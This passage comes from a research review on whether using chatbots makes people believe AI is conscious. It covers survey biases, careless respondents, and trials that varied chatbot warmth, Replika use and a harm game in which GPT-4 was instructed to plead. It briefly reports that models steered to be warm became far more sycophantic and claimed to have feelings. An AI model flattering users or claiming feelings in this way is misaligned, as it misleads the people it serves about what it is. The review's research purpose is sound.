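Loneliness may be both a cause and a consequence of chatbot use. The 12-month study found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. It also found that increased use predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. If both are true, adjusting for loneliness measured in the same survey would remove some confounding and possibly some of the real effect of use on belief, while not adjusting would leave both in the correlation.

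The best solution is to measure possible confounders before use begins, as Guingrich and Graziano did on the first day of their trial. Most surveys can't do this because their respondents have already been using chatbots for months or years. Researchers can at least report results with and without adjusting for the doubtful variables and explain which direction of influence each version assumes.

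### Errors in reported use and belief

Most studies rely on people's memory of how often they use a chatbot. Random errors in memory will make a real relationship between use and belief look weaker than it is, but the errors may not be random. Someone who is fond of a chatbot may remember their conversations with it better, and so report more use, than someone who uses it just as often to rewrite emails and feels nothing for it. This could make the relationship look stronger.

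Measures of belief have similar problems. Momentary moods and misreadings affect the answer to a single question more than they affect an average over many questions. If the true correlation were 0.20 and 40% of the variation in answers to the belief question were random error, the measured correlation would be about 0.15.

Most people's answers are also close to the bottom of the scale, as they were in the 2024 survey, so an ordinary correlation or regression depends heavily on the minority who gave high ratings. The choice of method can affect the result. In the same data, the correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking was −0.10 and statistically significant with the usual calculation, but −0.07 and not significant when Colombatto and colleagues used people's rank order instead.

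A single regression coefficient for such answers can't distinguish a small shift among many people from a large shift among a few. It would help to test first whether heavier users are more likely to choose anything above the minimum, and then whether, among people who do, heavier users give higher ratings.

Colombatto and colleagues also note that they relied on what people say about consciousness, and that implicit measures of behaviour might give a more nuanced picture. Someone who apologises to a chatbot may still give it the lowest rating for consciousness in a survey. If heavier users are more practised at giving the sensible answer, a survey could underestimate the effect of use on their intuitions.

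### Careless and insincere answers

Researchers in this field often pay people to answer questionnaires online. Some respondents want the money and don't read the questions. In its review of earlier work, *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* explains that these respondents can weaken correlations by answering at random or strengthen them by giving the same answer throughout.

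*Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the distortion can be. The researchers repeated a US government survey in which 4% of respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent infection, and also got 4%. They then added checks, including a question about whether respondents had ever had a fatal heart attack. In the second of their two samples, nobody who passed all the checks had intentionally swallowed a cleaning product to avoid the virus.

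Respondents who failed the checks also inflated correlations. In the first sample, dangerous cleaning practices explained 27% of the variation in health symptoms among those who failed, compared with 3.5% among those who passed. People who say "yes" to everything will claim both the practice and the symptoms, whether or not one causes the other.

Bogus responses are still a problem. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a survey of 11,114 US adults that the Pew Research Center ran in November 2024. Before any screening, 7% of respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. And 18% answered "yes" to at least one trap question, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station. Removing that 18% reduced the 7% to 1%.

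If 7% of AIMS respondents said "yes" to everything, they would make up more than a third of the 18.8% who said in 2023 that sentient AI exists. They would also claim to own AI devices and work with AI, which would create a correlation between contact and belief. People who claimed to be under 30 were less likely to pass Pew's checks, so careless answers could also exaggerate the relationship between age and belief.

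#### Could careless answers explain the companion chatbot result?

Suppose that 7% of participants in the 2024 survey didn't read the questions and answered 6 out of 7 for companion chatbot use and 85 out of 100 for consciousness. Suppose also that use and belief were unrelated among everyone else. We roughly estimate from the published averages that the whole sample would then show a correlation of about 0.32, almost exactly the size of the real one.

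The false correlation would also appear mainly for companion chatbots. Honest participants often gave high answers about the other two kinds of application, so careless participants would stand out much less on those questions.

However, the attention checks probably left few careless people in the sample. They asked which of two countries ChatGPT had just chosen, and Colombatto and colleagues excluded the 82 people who got less than 70% right. Each person saw about four checks, so someone who guessed every time had about a one in four chance of passing. If all 82 were guessing, about 25 other guessers would have passed, making up 6% of the final sample. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the 82 may have paid attention but forgotten the answers.

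The advice-taking results are also evidence against a large group of people who agree with everything. Participants pressed "y" to switch to ChatGPT's answer, so people who agree with everything should have switched more often than others. But heavier users of companion chatbots switched less often. People who pressed keys at random would fit that result better, since they would switch about 50% of the time, below the average of 58%. But if 6% of participants had also answered the use and consciousness questions at random, the correlation would be only about 0.05.

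Careless answers therefore probably explain some of the association with companion chatbot use, but are unlikely to explain most of it. Anyone could test this further with the public data, for example by removing participants who claimed to use all three kinds of application every day and checking how much the coefficient falls.

#### How common are such answers?

The share of careless respondents varies a lot between samples. *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”* reports that 25% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which supplies paid participants as Prolific does, claimed to have a made-up illness. All of them had successfully completed at least 95% of their previous tasks. Colombatto and colleagues and Guingrich and Graziano required a similar approval rating on Prolific. That requirement may not have kept out many careless people, though Prolific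 may have had fewer to begin with.

By contrast, checks in *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands* flagged only 2.5% of participants as mischievous. The participants were volunteers from an existing panel and seem to have taken the survey seriously. Surveys on strange subjects therefore do not always get a high rate of false answers.

Some respondents read the question carefully and lie, so attention checks wouldn't catch them. *Too humble for words* discusses people who report beliefs because they find them entertaining or outrageous, and argues that how many do so depends on who is asked and what the question is. "Is ChatGPT conscious?" seems like it could attract such answers.

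### Surveys of people who kept using chatbots

Some studies recruit only current users. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, for example, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. This makes sense for studying how those users are doing, but it leaves out everyone who tried a companion chatbot and stopped using it.

Suppose 100 people download an AI chatbot, and 30 of them think from the start that it might be conscious. After six months, 80% of those 30 are still using it, but only 20% of the other 70 are. That leaves 24 believers and 14 sceptics, so 63% of the remaining users are believers, compared with 30% of the original group. Belief is about twice as common among long-term users, even though nobody changed their mind.

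Comparing heavy users with light users reduces this problem but does not remove it. People who find a chatbot hollow may cut down gradually before they stop, so they would be light users at the time of the survey.

Restricting a survey to current users can also hide a relationship. Some people may keep using a companion chatbot because they think it cares about them, and others because it helps them practise a foreign language. Anyone with neither reason leaves. Among those who stay, people who aren't practising a language will tend to believe the chatbot cares about them, so language practice will seem to go with scepticism. If the language learners are the heaviest users, heavy use could appear to make people sceptical.

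In *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence*, Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared more and less experienced users among 502 people who had used generative AI. Researchers would learn more about cause from studies like this if they also included former users and asked them why they had stopped.

### Designs that can separate the explanations

Other designs can rule out some of these explanations, but each depends on an assumption of its own.

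| Design | What it adds to a single survey | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Panel that follows the same people | Shows whether changes in use come before changes in belief, and removes the influence of stable traits | Nothing else that changes over time affects both, and the surveys are close enough together to catch the order |
| Usage logs | Replace memory with a record of when and how long people used a chatbot | The logs cover all the relevant use, and people who share them are similar to people who don't |
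| Randomised encouragement to use | Creates a difference in use that has nothing to do with prior beliefs or traits | The encouragement affects belief only by changing use, and doesn't put anyone off using |
| Randomised exposure | Directly compares people assigned to use a chatbot with people assigned to something else | People do what they were assigned to do, and those who drop out do not distort the comparison |

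A panel survey compares each person's answers with their own earlier answers. If someone has always had a strong tendency to anthropomorphize, that tendency can't explain why they became more convinced between March and September that AI is conscious. But a divorce in June might have made them lonelier and more interested in Replika. And if people form an opinion of a chatbot in the first week, surveys six months apart will show that use and belief rose together, but not which rose first.

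Usage logs would show whether a self-described daily user spends two minutes or two hours a day with a chatbot, but they would not reduce confounding. Instead of collecting logs, Guingrich and Graziano had participants upload time-stamped screenshots from the start and end of each session. That is practical in a trial with 183 paid participants, but would be hard to ask of thousands of people for a year.

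Randomised encouragement is useful when researchers can't control who uses a chatbot. They could offer a free subscription to half of a large sample, chosen at random. Suppose 60% of people who get the offer become weekly users, compared with 40% of the others, and 12% of those who get it later believe AI is conscious, compared with 10% of the others. The offer raised use by 20 percentage points and belief by 2. Dividing 2 by 20 gives an estimated increase in belief of 10 percentage points among people who became weekly users because of the offer.

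The estimate would be wrong if the offer itself changed opinions, for example by advertising the chatbot as a friend who understands you. Researchers would also need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12%.

Randomised exposure needs fewer people because it creates a bigger difference in use, but it can only show the effects of what the researchers randomise. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, by text or voice and with different types of conversation. Because every group used a chatbot, the study can compare ways of using one, but it can't compare use with non-use.

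Randomisation makes groups similar at the start of a trial, but dropouts can make them differ by the end. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 28 of the 183 participants left early, 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the word-game group. The numbers are similar, but the reasons could differ. If people who found Replika tedious left the chatbot group while busy people left the other, the remaining chatbot users would be a little more inclined to see a mind in Replika than the remaining word-game players.

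Even a trial without dropouts measures the effect of assigned use on people who agreed to take part. Someone paid by a researcher to talk to Replika for ten minutes a day may react differently than if they had sought out a companion themselves. People who seek one out might be affected more because they want it to have feelings, or less because they already think it does.

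## Experiments in which people see or use a chatbot once

Researchers can remove self-selection by deciding who sees a chatbot. In the simplest version, participants read a few of its replies or talk to it for several minutes, then rate how much of a mind it has. These experiments can show whether contact changes belief at all, but they provide little evidence about months of use. Now that most US adults use a language model every week, the experiments increasingly measure the effect of another conversation rather than a first one.

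### Reading replies and having a conversation

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments with models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Participants rated how much agency and experience a chatbot had. Some read short examples of its replies, and others talked to it in real time.

One of the researchers summarised the results in a column for Psychology Today, which also appeared on QOSHE as *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). Across the experiments, people tended to attribute more mind to a chatbot after exposure to it. Even a short demonstration raised ratings of agency and, in some cases, experience. The column does not report the size of these changes.

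People may rate a chatbot higher on agency only because they found it clever, so exposure could have a smaller and less reliable effect on beliefs about sentience than on "mind perception" as a whole.

Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint of this research as showing that three answers from ChatGPT were enough to raise attributions. According to the preprint's title, the effect depended on how readily people anthropomorphize, so it seems to have been stronger in some readers than in others.

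Reading chosen examples sometimes raised ratings more than talking to the chatbot did. The researchers think this happened because people who could ask anything mostly asked factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the chosen examples showed humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. This fits the South Korean survey, in which many participants gave lower consciousness ratings to passages that mainly showed knowledge.

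The explanation is plausible, but people who talk to a chatbot may also see it make mistakes or flatly deny being conscious, and selected examples can leave those out. A direct test would be to have half of the participants ask the chatbot for information and the other half ask about its opinions and feelings. If the explanation is right, only the second group should see much more mind in the chatbot afterwards.

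The conversations were more like ordinary use of a general chatbot, while the chosen examples were more like striking screenshots shared by a friend. Other people's conversations could therefore make some people more inclined to see a mind in AI than their own conversations do.

Participants who had more exposure to chatbots before the experiments attributed more mind to chatbots overall. Like the positive correlations from the surveys, this one does not show whether exposure caused the difference.

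The two results together can't mean that each conversation adds the same lasting amount to belief. If every conversation permanently added one point on a 100-point scale, a daily user would go from the bottom to the top in a little over three months. Yet in the 2024 survey, people who used general chatbots more than once a day rated ChatGPT's consciousness only about 2 points higher than people who had never used one, after adjustment for other kinds of use. The effect of a session may fade quickly, or the first few replies may produce most of it.

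### Rating the same chatbot twice

Some of the increase may also come from asking people the same questions twice. In a before-and-after design, participants rate a chatbot, read its replies or talk to it, and then rate it again. Jacobs and colleagues appear to rely at least partly on this design.

When people answer the same question before and after seeing a chatbot's replies, they can often work out what the researcher is looking for, which weakens this design. Someone who rates ChatGPT's capacity for joy, reads three impressive replies and then gets the same question again will probably guess that the replies were meant to change the rating. A cooperative participant might go from 10 to 15 to be helpful, or because repeating the first answer would look inattentive. Psychologists call the cues that prompt such guesses demand characteristics.

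A control group reduces the problem. The researcher randomly assigns some people to see the chatbot and others to see something else, and everyone rates the chatbot once. Participants may still guess that the researcher hopes for high ratings, but they have no earlier answer to adjust and don't know what the other group saw.

The drawback of collecting only one rating per person is that the study needs many more participants. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points, as consciousness ratings did in 2024, and that people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8 (an invented figure). If each person gave two ratings, a study would need about 100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise. With one rating per person, it would need nearly 500 people in each of two groups.

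Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people to rate their own minds before and after reading a language model's responses. People rated their own agency and experience higher afterwards. The researchers interpret this as an effect of anthropomorphising the models, and people may well come to value their own feelings more after comparing themselves with a machine. But a chatbot's replies contain no new information about the reader's capacity to feel, and ratings would also rise if people tend to give higher ratings the second time they answer. The same tendency could explain some of the rise in ratings of chatbots.

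Jacobs reports in his thesis that participants in that study also became less inclined to think of agency and experience as uniquely human, which a general upward drift in ratings can't explain. Guesses about the researchers' aims could still have influenced both answers. Having participants also rate a dog and a thermostat at both times would help, since a chatbot's replies shouldn't change anyone's mind about either.

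### A chatbot instructed to express pain

Demand characteristics should have the most influence when the researcher's aim is obvious, and the aim was hard to miss in Allen and Caviola's *Reluctance to Harm AI* (2025). They had 394 people on Prolific play a three-round game with GPT-4, which they had instructed to simulate sentience. In each round, participants could "harm" the AI for a small payment or leave it alone. If they harmed it, it produced a long, vivid description of its pain and pleaded with them to stop. If they left it alone, it expressed gratitude and relief.

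Participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer before and after the game, from 0 (none) to 100 (comparable to humans). Caviola reports that the average rose from 9.5 to 15.1. Most participants remained sceptical and tended to treat the AI's expressions of feeling as pretence.

The 5.6-point rise is only about 6% of the distance from the starting average to the top of the scale, and the pleading may have caused even less than that. The same people gave both ratings, and all of them met an AI that expressed either pain or gratitude, so we can't tell from the two averages how much of the rise came from those expressions and how much came from playing the game or answering twice.

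One short conversation seems able to change the average person's belief only a little, even when the AI insists that it feels. The effect may be larger in other settings. A chatbot that begs for mercy whenever someone presses a button for money looks scripted, and an unexpected remark late in a private conversation might be more convincing. Caviola likewise points to the experiment's artificial context and brevity, and suggests that companion chatbots might have more influence.

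An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If nine in ten participants had not moved and the rest had moved up by 56 points, the average would still have risen by 5.6. For an AI company with 100 million users, that pattern would mean 10 million people whose view of the product had changed that much after a few minutes.

A small effect from a single conversation is also compatible with a large effect over months of use. In the 2024 survey, the most frequent users of companion chatbots rated ChatGPT's consciousness about 31.5 points higher than people who had never used one. If use caused the whole difference, fewer than six rises of the size that Allen and Caviola found would account for it, provided that the rises lasted and added up. The comparison is rough because one rating was of consciousness and the other was of the capacity to suffer.

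#### Reluctance without belief

Although participants doubted that the AI could suffer, they harmed it in only 1.8 of the 3 rounds on average. In a later version, *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 US participants played with GPT-4o and harmed it in 1.4 rounds on average, passing up the money slightly more than half the time.

Those who refrained may have had reasons other than a secret belief that the AI felt pain. Some may have thought that even a small chance of suffering outweighed a small bonus. Others may have disliked reading the pleas, or not wanted a researcher to see them being cruel. A version of the experiment in which the AI responded to harm with a plain message such as "10 points lost" would show how much of the reluctance came from the emotional language.

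Still, in the later version, participants became less willing to harm the AI as the game went on. They made their first choice before seeing any of its reactions, so the decline is some evidence that the reactions influenced how they treated it. People who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm it, which suggests that ordinary moral attitudes, and not only the wish to collect points, influenced the choice. A single session may therefore change how people treat an AI more easily than it changes whether they think it can feel.

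### Forty pieces of advice

The 2024 survey includes a randomised comparison in which people gave each rating only once. Colombatto and colleagues had 209 participants do the advice-taking task before rating ChatGPT and 201 do it afterwards. Those who did the task first had seen 40 choices with ChatGPT's name on them before rating it.

| Rating (1–100) | Average after the advice task | Average before it | Difference (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
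|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 24.2 | 18.7 | 5.5 (0.1 to 10.8) | 0.76 |
| Experience | 13.6 | 10.9 | 2.7 (−1.0 to 6.4) | 0.29 |
| Intelligence | 60.3 | 58.5 | 1.8 (−3.0 to 6.7) | 0.14 |

For consciousness, the difference was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If task order made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 4.5% of such studies. But the Bayes factor was 0.76, meaning that the data were about 1.3 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

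The two results are compatible because the p-value measures only how badly the data fit the hypothesis of no difference, while the Bayes factor compares that fit with the fit of an alternative hypothesis. Data that fit the first hypothesis badly may not fit the alternative any better. Colombatto and colleagues used their statistics software's default alternative, which gives even odds that any real difference is larger than about 0.7 standard deviations, or roughly 20 points on this scale. A gap of 5.5 points is a little surprising if task order has no effect, but also if the effect is as likely as not to exceed 20 points.

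A researcher who expected smaller effects would choose a different rival hypothesis. If that hypothesis included a 50% chance that the difference was larger than 0.2 standard deviations, or about 5.5 points, the Bayes factor would be roughly 1.6. That would slightly favour a difference, but it is far below the threshold of 3 that Colombatto and colleagues set for their main analysis.

The result also calls for caution because the comparison was exploratory and was one of three. If task order had no effect on any rating and the three tests were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. The Bayes factors for experience and intelligence point more clearly towards no difference. It would be odd for contact with ChatGPT to make people think it more conscious without making them think it much more capable of feeling or reasoning.

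The contact was also very limited. Participants read lines such as "ChatGPT's choice: Germany", but saw no fluent prose or expressions of feeling. The answers came from earlier human participants and were right only 62% of the time. Perhaps treating ChatGPT as an adviser with its own opinions was enough to make it seem more like a person.

Tiredness is a less convincing explanation. People who have just answered 40 questions about populations might click at random more often, which would pull a low average towards the middle of the scale. But if random clicking had added 5.5 points to the consciousness ratings, it should also have added about 7 points to the experience ratings, which rose by less than 3.

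The difference in consciousness ratings is almost exactly the size of the rise in Allen and Caviola's game. The scales differ, so the match may mean nothing. But if 40 country names can shift an average rating about as much as vivid descriptions of agony, the descriptions may have contributed less to that rise than it seems.

### Descriptions without contact

People also hear about chatbots from advertisements, news stories and friends, and a description alone can change what people attribute to chatbots. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 470 participants videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A control group saw no video.

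Participants then rated 40 mental capacities. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports that the companion video raised these ratings, while the machine and tool videos did not change them. A general wish to please the researchers can't easily explain this, because people who watched the other videos would have had that wish too. But the companion video may have made the expected answer more obvious.

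If a researcher introduces a chatbot as a friend, lets people talk to it and then finds higher ratings than in an unexposed group, the introduction may therefore explain the difference as much as the conversation does. To separate the two effects, the researcher would need to give both groups the same description.

The machine video is also relevant to the prediction that technical knowledge reduces attribution. It influenced other attitudes, such as trust in the models' outputs, so viewers evidently took it in, but it did not make them less inclined to attribute mental capacities to the models. Most people may already think of a language model as a machine and so have learned nothing new from the video. A short video also gives viewers only a limited understanding of how a model works, so deeper knowledge could still have an effect.

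Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people a news story that used either human-like or computational metaphors for language models. The choice of metaphor had no detectable effect on how participants rated the models' minds. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, but its capacity for experience below that of everything else they rated except robots.

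Stone's result could be consistent with the one from the videos. The companion video gave language models a social role, and people expect a companion to care about them. A metaphor in a news story is a subtler cue, and readers may not notice it. Stone's study could also have missed a small effect. If half of the participants read each version, the study had more than a one-in-three chance of missing a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which was the size of the task-order difference for consciousness.

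Familiarity with AI may affect how much such wording matters. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* found that participants with less experience of AI held an AI more responsible when a text described it as acting than when the text described it as a tool. Participants with more experience showed the opposite trend. The paper concludes that experience can protect people against this kind of framing.

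Responsibility has more to do with agency than with sentience. Experience with AI was also not randomly assigned, so something else about experienced users could have protected them. But if beliefs about sentience work the same way, an advertisement for an AI friend would most influence people who had never used one. Experiments that test how descriptions of AI affect people would then tend to find smaller effects as the public becomes more familiar with AI.

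Ladak and Caviola, as Caviola recounts, asked people to imagine an hour-long video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague, Emma, who seems human in every way. Participants then learned that Emma is an AI and that experts all agree Emma's feelings are real. They still attributed very little feeling to Emma, and 70% of them attributed more to an ant. Other participants imagined dealing with Emma regularly for a year. Their ratings were only marginally higher, and the average was still below the ant's.

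People who read a paragraph about Emma and imagine a year of conversations can apply what they already believe about machines, without any shared history that might make those beliefs uncomfortable. Their ratings are therefore better evidence of how firmly they already held those beliefs than of how a year of real conversations with Emma would affect them.

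## Randomised trials of use over weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different chatbots and had them talk for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers recruited participants on Prolific to match the census on age, gender and race.

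### A warm chatbot or a cold one

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, and the trial randomly assigned which version they used. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, with a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. The warmest version joked, talked about itself, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The coldest was formal and impersonal, and the middle version was the unmodified model.

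The trial steered models to be warm or cold rather than instructing them, because users can override instructions. In a test with simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point warmth scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Participants therefore could not easily change the warmth of the model they were assigned.

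Chance also decided whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

At the end of the four weeks, participants answered questions about AI assistants in general on scales from 0 to 100. One question was how conscious or sentient AI assistants seem during an interaction, and another was whether they actually are. Kirk and colleagues pooled the second question with four related ones: whether AI can feel emotions, is aware of its own existence, is upset by insults and is pleased by thanks.

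People who talked to one of the two warm versions gave ratings 11.0 points higher for seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher for actually being conscious than people who talked to one of the two cold versions. Most participants still thought AI was not really conscious. Emotional topics raised the rating for seeming conscious by 5.4 points compared with policy debates, and memory raised it by 4.5.

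Someone who has spent a month with a model that talks about its feelings can truthfully say that AI seems conscious without believing that it is. The 4.9-point difference is therefore the better estimate of the effect on belief.

The trial does not show which part of the warm manner was responsible. The warm versions claimed to have feelings, and some participants may have believed them. Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting Kirk and colleagues tested to 89% at the warmest, though these settings were somewhat more extreme than those in the trial. A participant who wondered aloud whether the model had feelings would probably have got more encouragement from a warm version.

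Participants didn't rate AI consciousness before the trial, so the warm versions may have raised belief, the cold ones may have lowered it, or both. Belief rose in a roughly straight line from the coldest version to the warmest, which fits an effect in both directions. On that line, belief is about 3.3 points higher with the warmest version than with the ordinary Llama. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over a quarter of the way from the ordinary Llama to the warmest version. Belief would therefore be only about one point higher after a month with such a model than after a month with the ordinary Llama.

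*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with simulated users, which were language models playing people chatting with an assistant. The assistant's social style barely changed how much mind the simulated users attributed to it, and memory made a difference only with some of the models playing users. Nine of the thirteen personal characteristics given to the simulated users raised attribution on average.

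The study by Yan and colleagues gives little reason to doubt the result with real participants. They looked for attribution in the wording of messages and did not ask about beliefs. The effects also changed with the model that played the user, so they may reflect those models more than people.

### Twenty conversations or one

All these results concern the model's manner, which can vary independently of how much contact a person has with it. To study the amount of contact, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 other people from the same pool, who had a single session and answered the consciousness questions about a month later. The warm versions raised belief that AI is conscious by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated interactions before they generalise from one AI to AI systems as a whole.

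The warm manner probably had a larger effect in the month-long trial than in the single-session trial, although the fact that only the month-long result was significant does not establish this. The p-values imply 95% intervals no wider than 2.0 to 7.9 points for the month-long trial and −1.2 to 2.9 for the single-session trial. The difference between the effects is about 4 points, with an interval no wider than 0.5 to 7.6. This calculation assumes that the analysis allowed for the correlation between each person's five answers. If it didn't, the true intervals are wider.

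The month-long trial may have found a larger effect because participants had more conversations, or because of when they were asked. They rated AI consciousness in their final session, just after talking to the model, whereas people in the single-session trial gave their ratings a month after their only conversation. A single conversation could have raised belief by five points for a day or a week, with the effect fading before the ratings. Researchers could separate the two explanations by questioning some single-session participants on the same day and some month-long participants a month after they finish.

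People were also not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. Someone who signs up for 21 sessions may be more interested in AI than someone who signs up for two, and perhaps easier to influence.

Even if repetition strengthened the effect of warmth, belief might not have risen with contact. For example, the average rating might be 20 with a warm model and 19 with a cold one after one session, then 18 and 13 after a month. The effect of warmth would have grown from 1 point to 5, but belief would have fallen in both groups.

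To detect a change like that, we would need to compare the average level of belief in the two trials. Kirk and colleagues make this comparison for wellbeing and the wish for AI companionship, but for belief in AI consciousness they report only the effects within each trial. Their data are public, so others could make the comparison, but without random assignment between the trials it would be weak evidence about cause. The trials show that a model's social manner can change belief, but not whether the amount of contact does.

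They did find a difference in behaviour. At the end, participants were told that the researchers would shut down the servers, and they could say goodbye to the model or leave at once. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, although they weren't paid for the extra time. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had had a single session. But goodbyes were also common among people who used the coldest version of the model, so saying goodbye is weak evidence that someone thought the model could feel anything.

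### Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, unlike the UK trials, randomised whether people used a chatbot at all. One group used Replika, and the other played Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword from the New York Times. Both groups typed words into an app on their own, so they differed mainly in whether the app conversed with them.

On days 7, 14 and 21, one group answered questions about Replika's mind, and the other answered the same questions about the word games. Some players attributed mental states to the games, perhaps because they saw them as opponents. Because the groups rated different things, comparing their ratings could show that a chatbot seems more human than a word game, but not that using a chatbot changes what people believe about it.

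The ratings also cover more than consciousness and sentience. Five of the 22 questions are about agency, and others are about whether Replika seems lively or responsive.

Guingrich and Graziano do not report whether ratings of Replika rose or fell between day 7 and day 21. Their trend analysis covers five other outcomes, such as loneliness and social health. Participants first rated Replika on day 7, so the trial also can't show how ratings changed in the first week, when people had most to learn about the chatbot.

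The evidence tentatively suggests that the people who anthropomorphised Replika most were already inclined to. In the more cautious of the two exploratory analyses, both participants' attitudes to AI on the first day and their initial belief that AI is conscious predicted their later ratings. In the other analysis, by contrast, people who initially attributed more experience to AI later anthropomorphised Replika less, but that analysis kept so many predictors that this result may well be noise.

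The correlation between desire for company and anthropomorphism was 0.34 on day 7, 0.45 on day 14 and 0.38 on day 21. If using Replika had continued to increase anthropomorphism most among the people who most wanted company, we might expect the correlation to keep growing. It didn't clearly do so, but changes of this size could be chance, and the whole effect could have occurred in the first seven days.

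Using the chatbot may have made people want company more, which could in turn lead them to see more of a mind in it. On day 7, desire for company averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the chatbot group, compared with 1.46 in the word-game group. The gap was similar on day 14, but there was no significant difference by day 21, so any effect on how much of a mind people see in a chatbot might be temporary.

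The trial's public data may still allow a better test. Both groups answered questions about AI in general on the first day and in all three later surveys. If the later surveys repeated the first day's questions about AI consciousness, the data would show whether belief changed more among Replika users than among word-game players. That comparison would come closer to isolating the effect of use than anything Guingrich and Graziano report.

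However, the trial was likely to detect only a fairly large effect. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Judging by the spread of the Replika ratings, that is about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, or a tenth of its range. The trial would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in the UK trial, which was about a twentieth of the range.

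### Trials with other aims

Fang and colleagues' four-week trial of ChatGPT was about loneliness, social contact and dependence. The question closest to attribution of mind, asked at the end, was how far the AI was affected by participants' emotions and shared them. People who thought it did were more emotionally dependent on it. Fang and colleagues used these answers to predict dependence and did not treat them as a possible effect of the randomly assigned voice or topic.

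Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues that comes closer to randomising how much people use chatbots socially. Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot such as Copilot, Gemini or ChatGPT about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, and told 60 others to use AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to their chatbots. People who saw the AI as more human-like were also more attached, but this correlation within the trial does not show that the encouragement made the AI seem more human.

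The table lists what each trial randomised and its closest measure of attribution. The last column gives, in standard deviations, the smallest difference between two groups that a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Trial | What chance decided | Closest measure of attribution | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Warmth, topic, memory | Whether AI seems conscious and is conscious | 0.15 |
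| Kirk and colleagues, one session | Warmth, topic, memory | The same, a month later | 0.17 |
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Text or voice, topic | Whether the AI shares the user's emotions | 0.22 |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Replika or word games | 22 questions about Replika or the games | 0.45 |
| Chandra and colleagues, five weeks | Encouraged or ordinary use | How human-like the AI is | 0.47 |

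The trials with the most statistical power did not randomise the amount of use, and the two that did randomise it could easily have missed a modest effect.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants chatted with an AI companion called Day for a month. Interviewers then revealed in stages how the system worked, to see how this knowledge changed the agency that participants attributed to Day. A similar study that asked about the chatbot's feelings, and included a group that learned nothing about the system, would test whether technical knowledge lowers belief in AI sentience among people who already know a chatbot well.

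### Assigned use and chosen use

Random assignment protects only some of the comparisons in a trial from selection bias. The safest is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to one condition with everyone assigned to another, whatever they went on to do. Comparing heavy users of the chatbot with light users reintroduces selection bias, because participants chose how much to use it.

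A hypothetical trial assigns 100 people to use a chatbot and 100 to play word games. In each group, half the people start with a belief rating of 30 and half with 10, and nobody's rating changes. In the chatbot group, the people who started at 30 enjoy the chatbot and use it for 20 minutes a day, while those who started at 10 stop after the required five. Both groups still average 20 at the end, so comparing them correctly shows no effect. But within the chatbot group, heavy users rate AI 20 points higher than light users, and a researcher who compared people by minutes of use would wrongly conclude that the chatbot caused the difference.

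Fang and colleagues asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, but participants largely chose how long they spent, and average daily use ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their loneliness and dependence early in the study. The adjustment helps, but it can't account for people who may have talked to the chatbot more because their lives got worse during the month.

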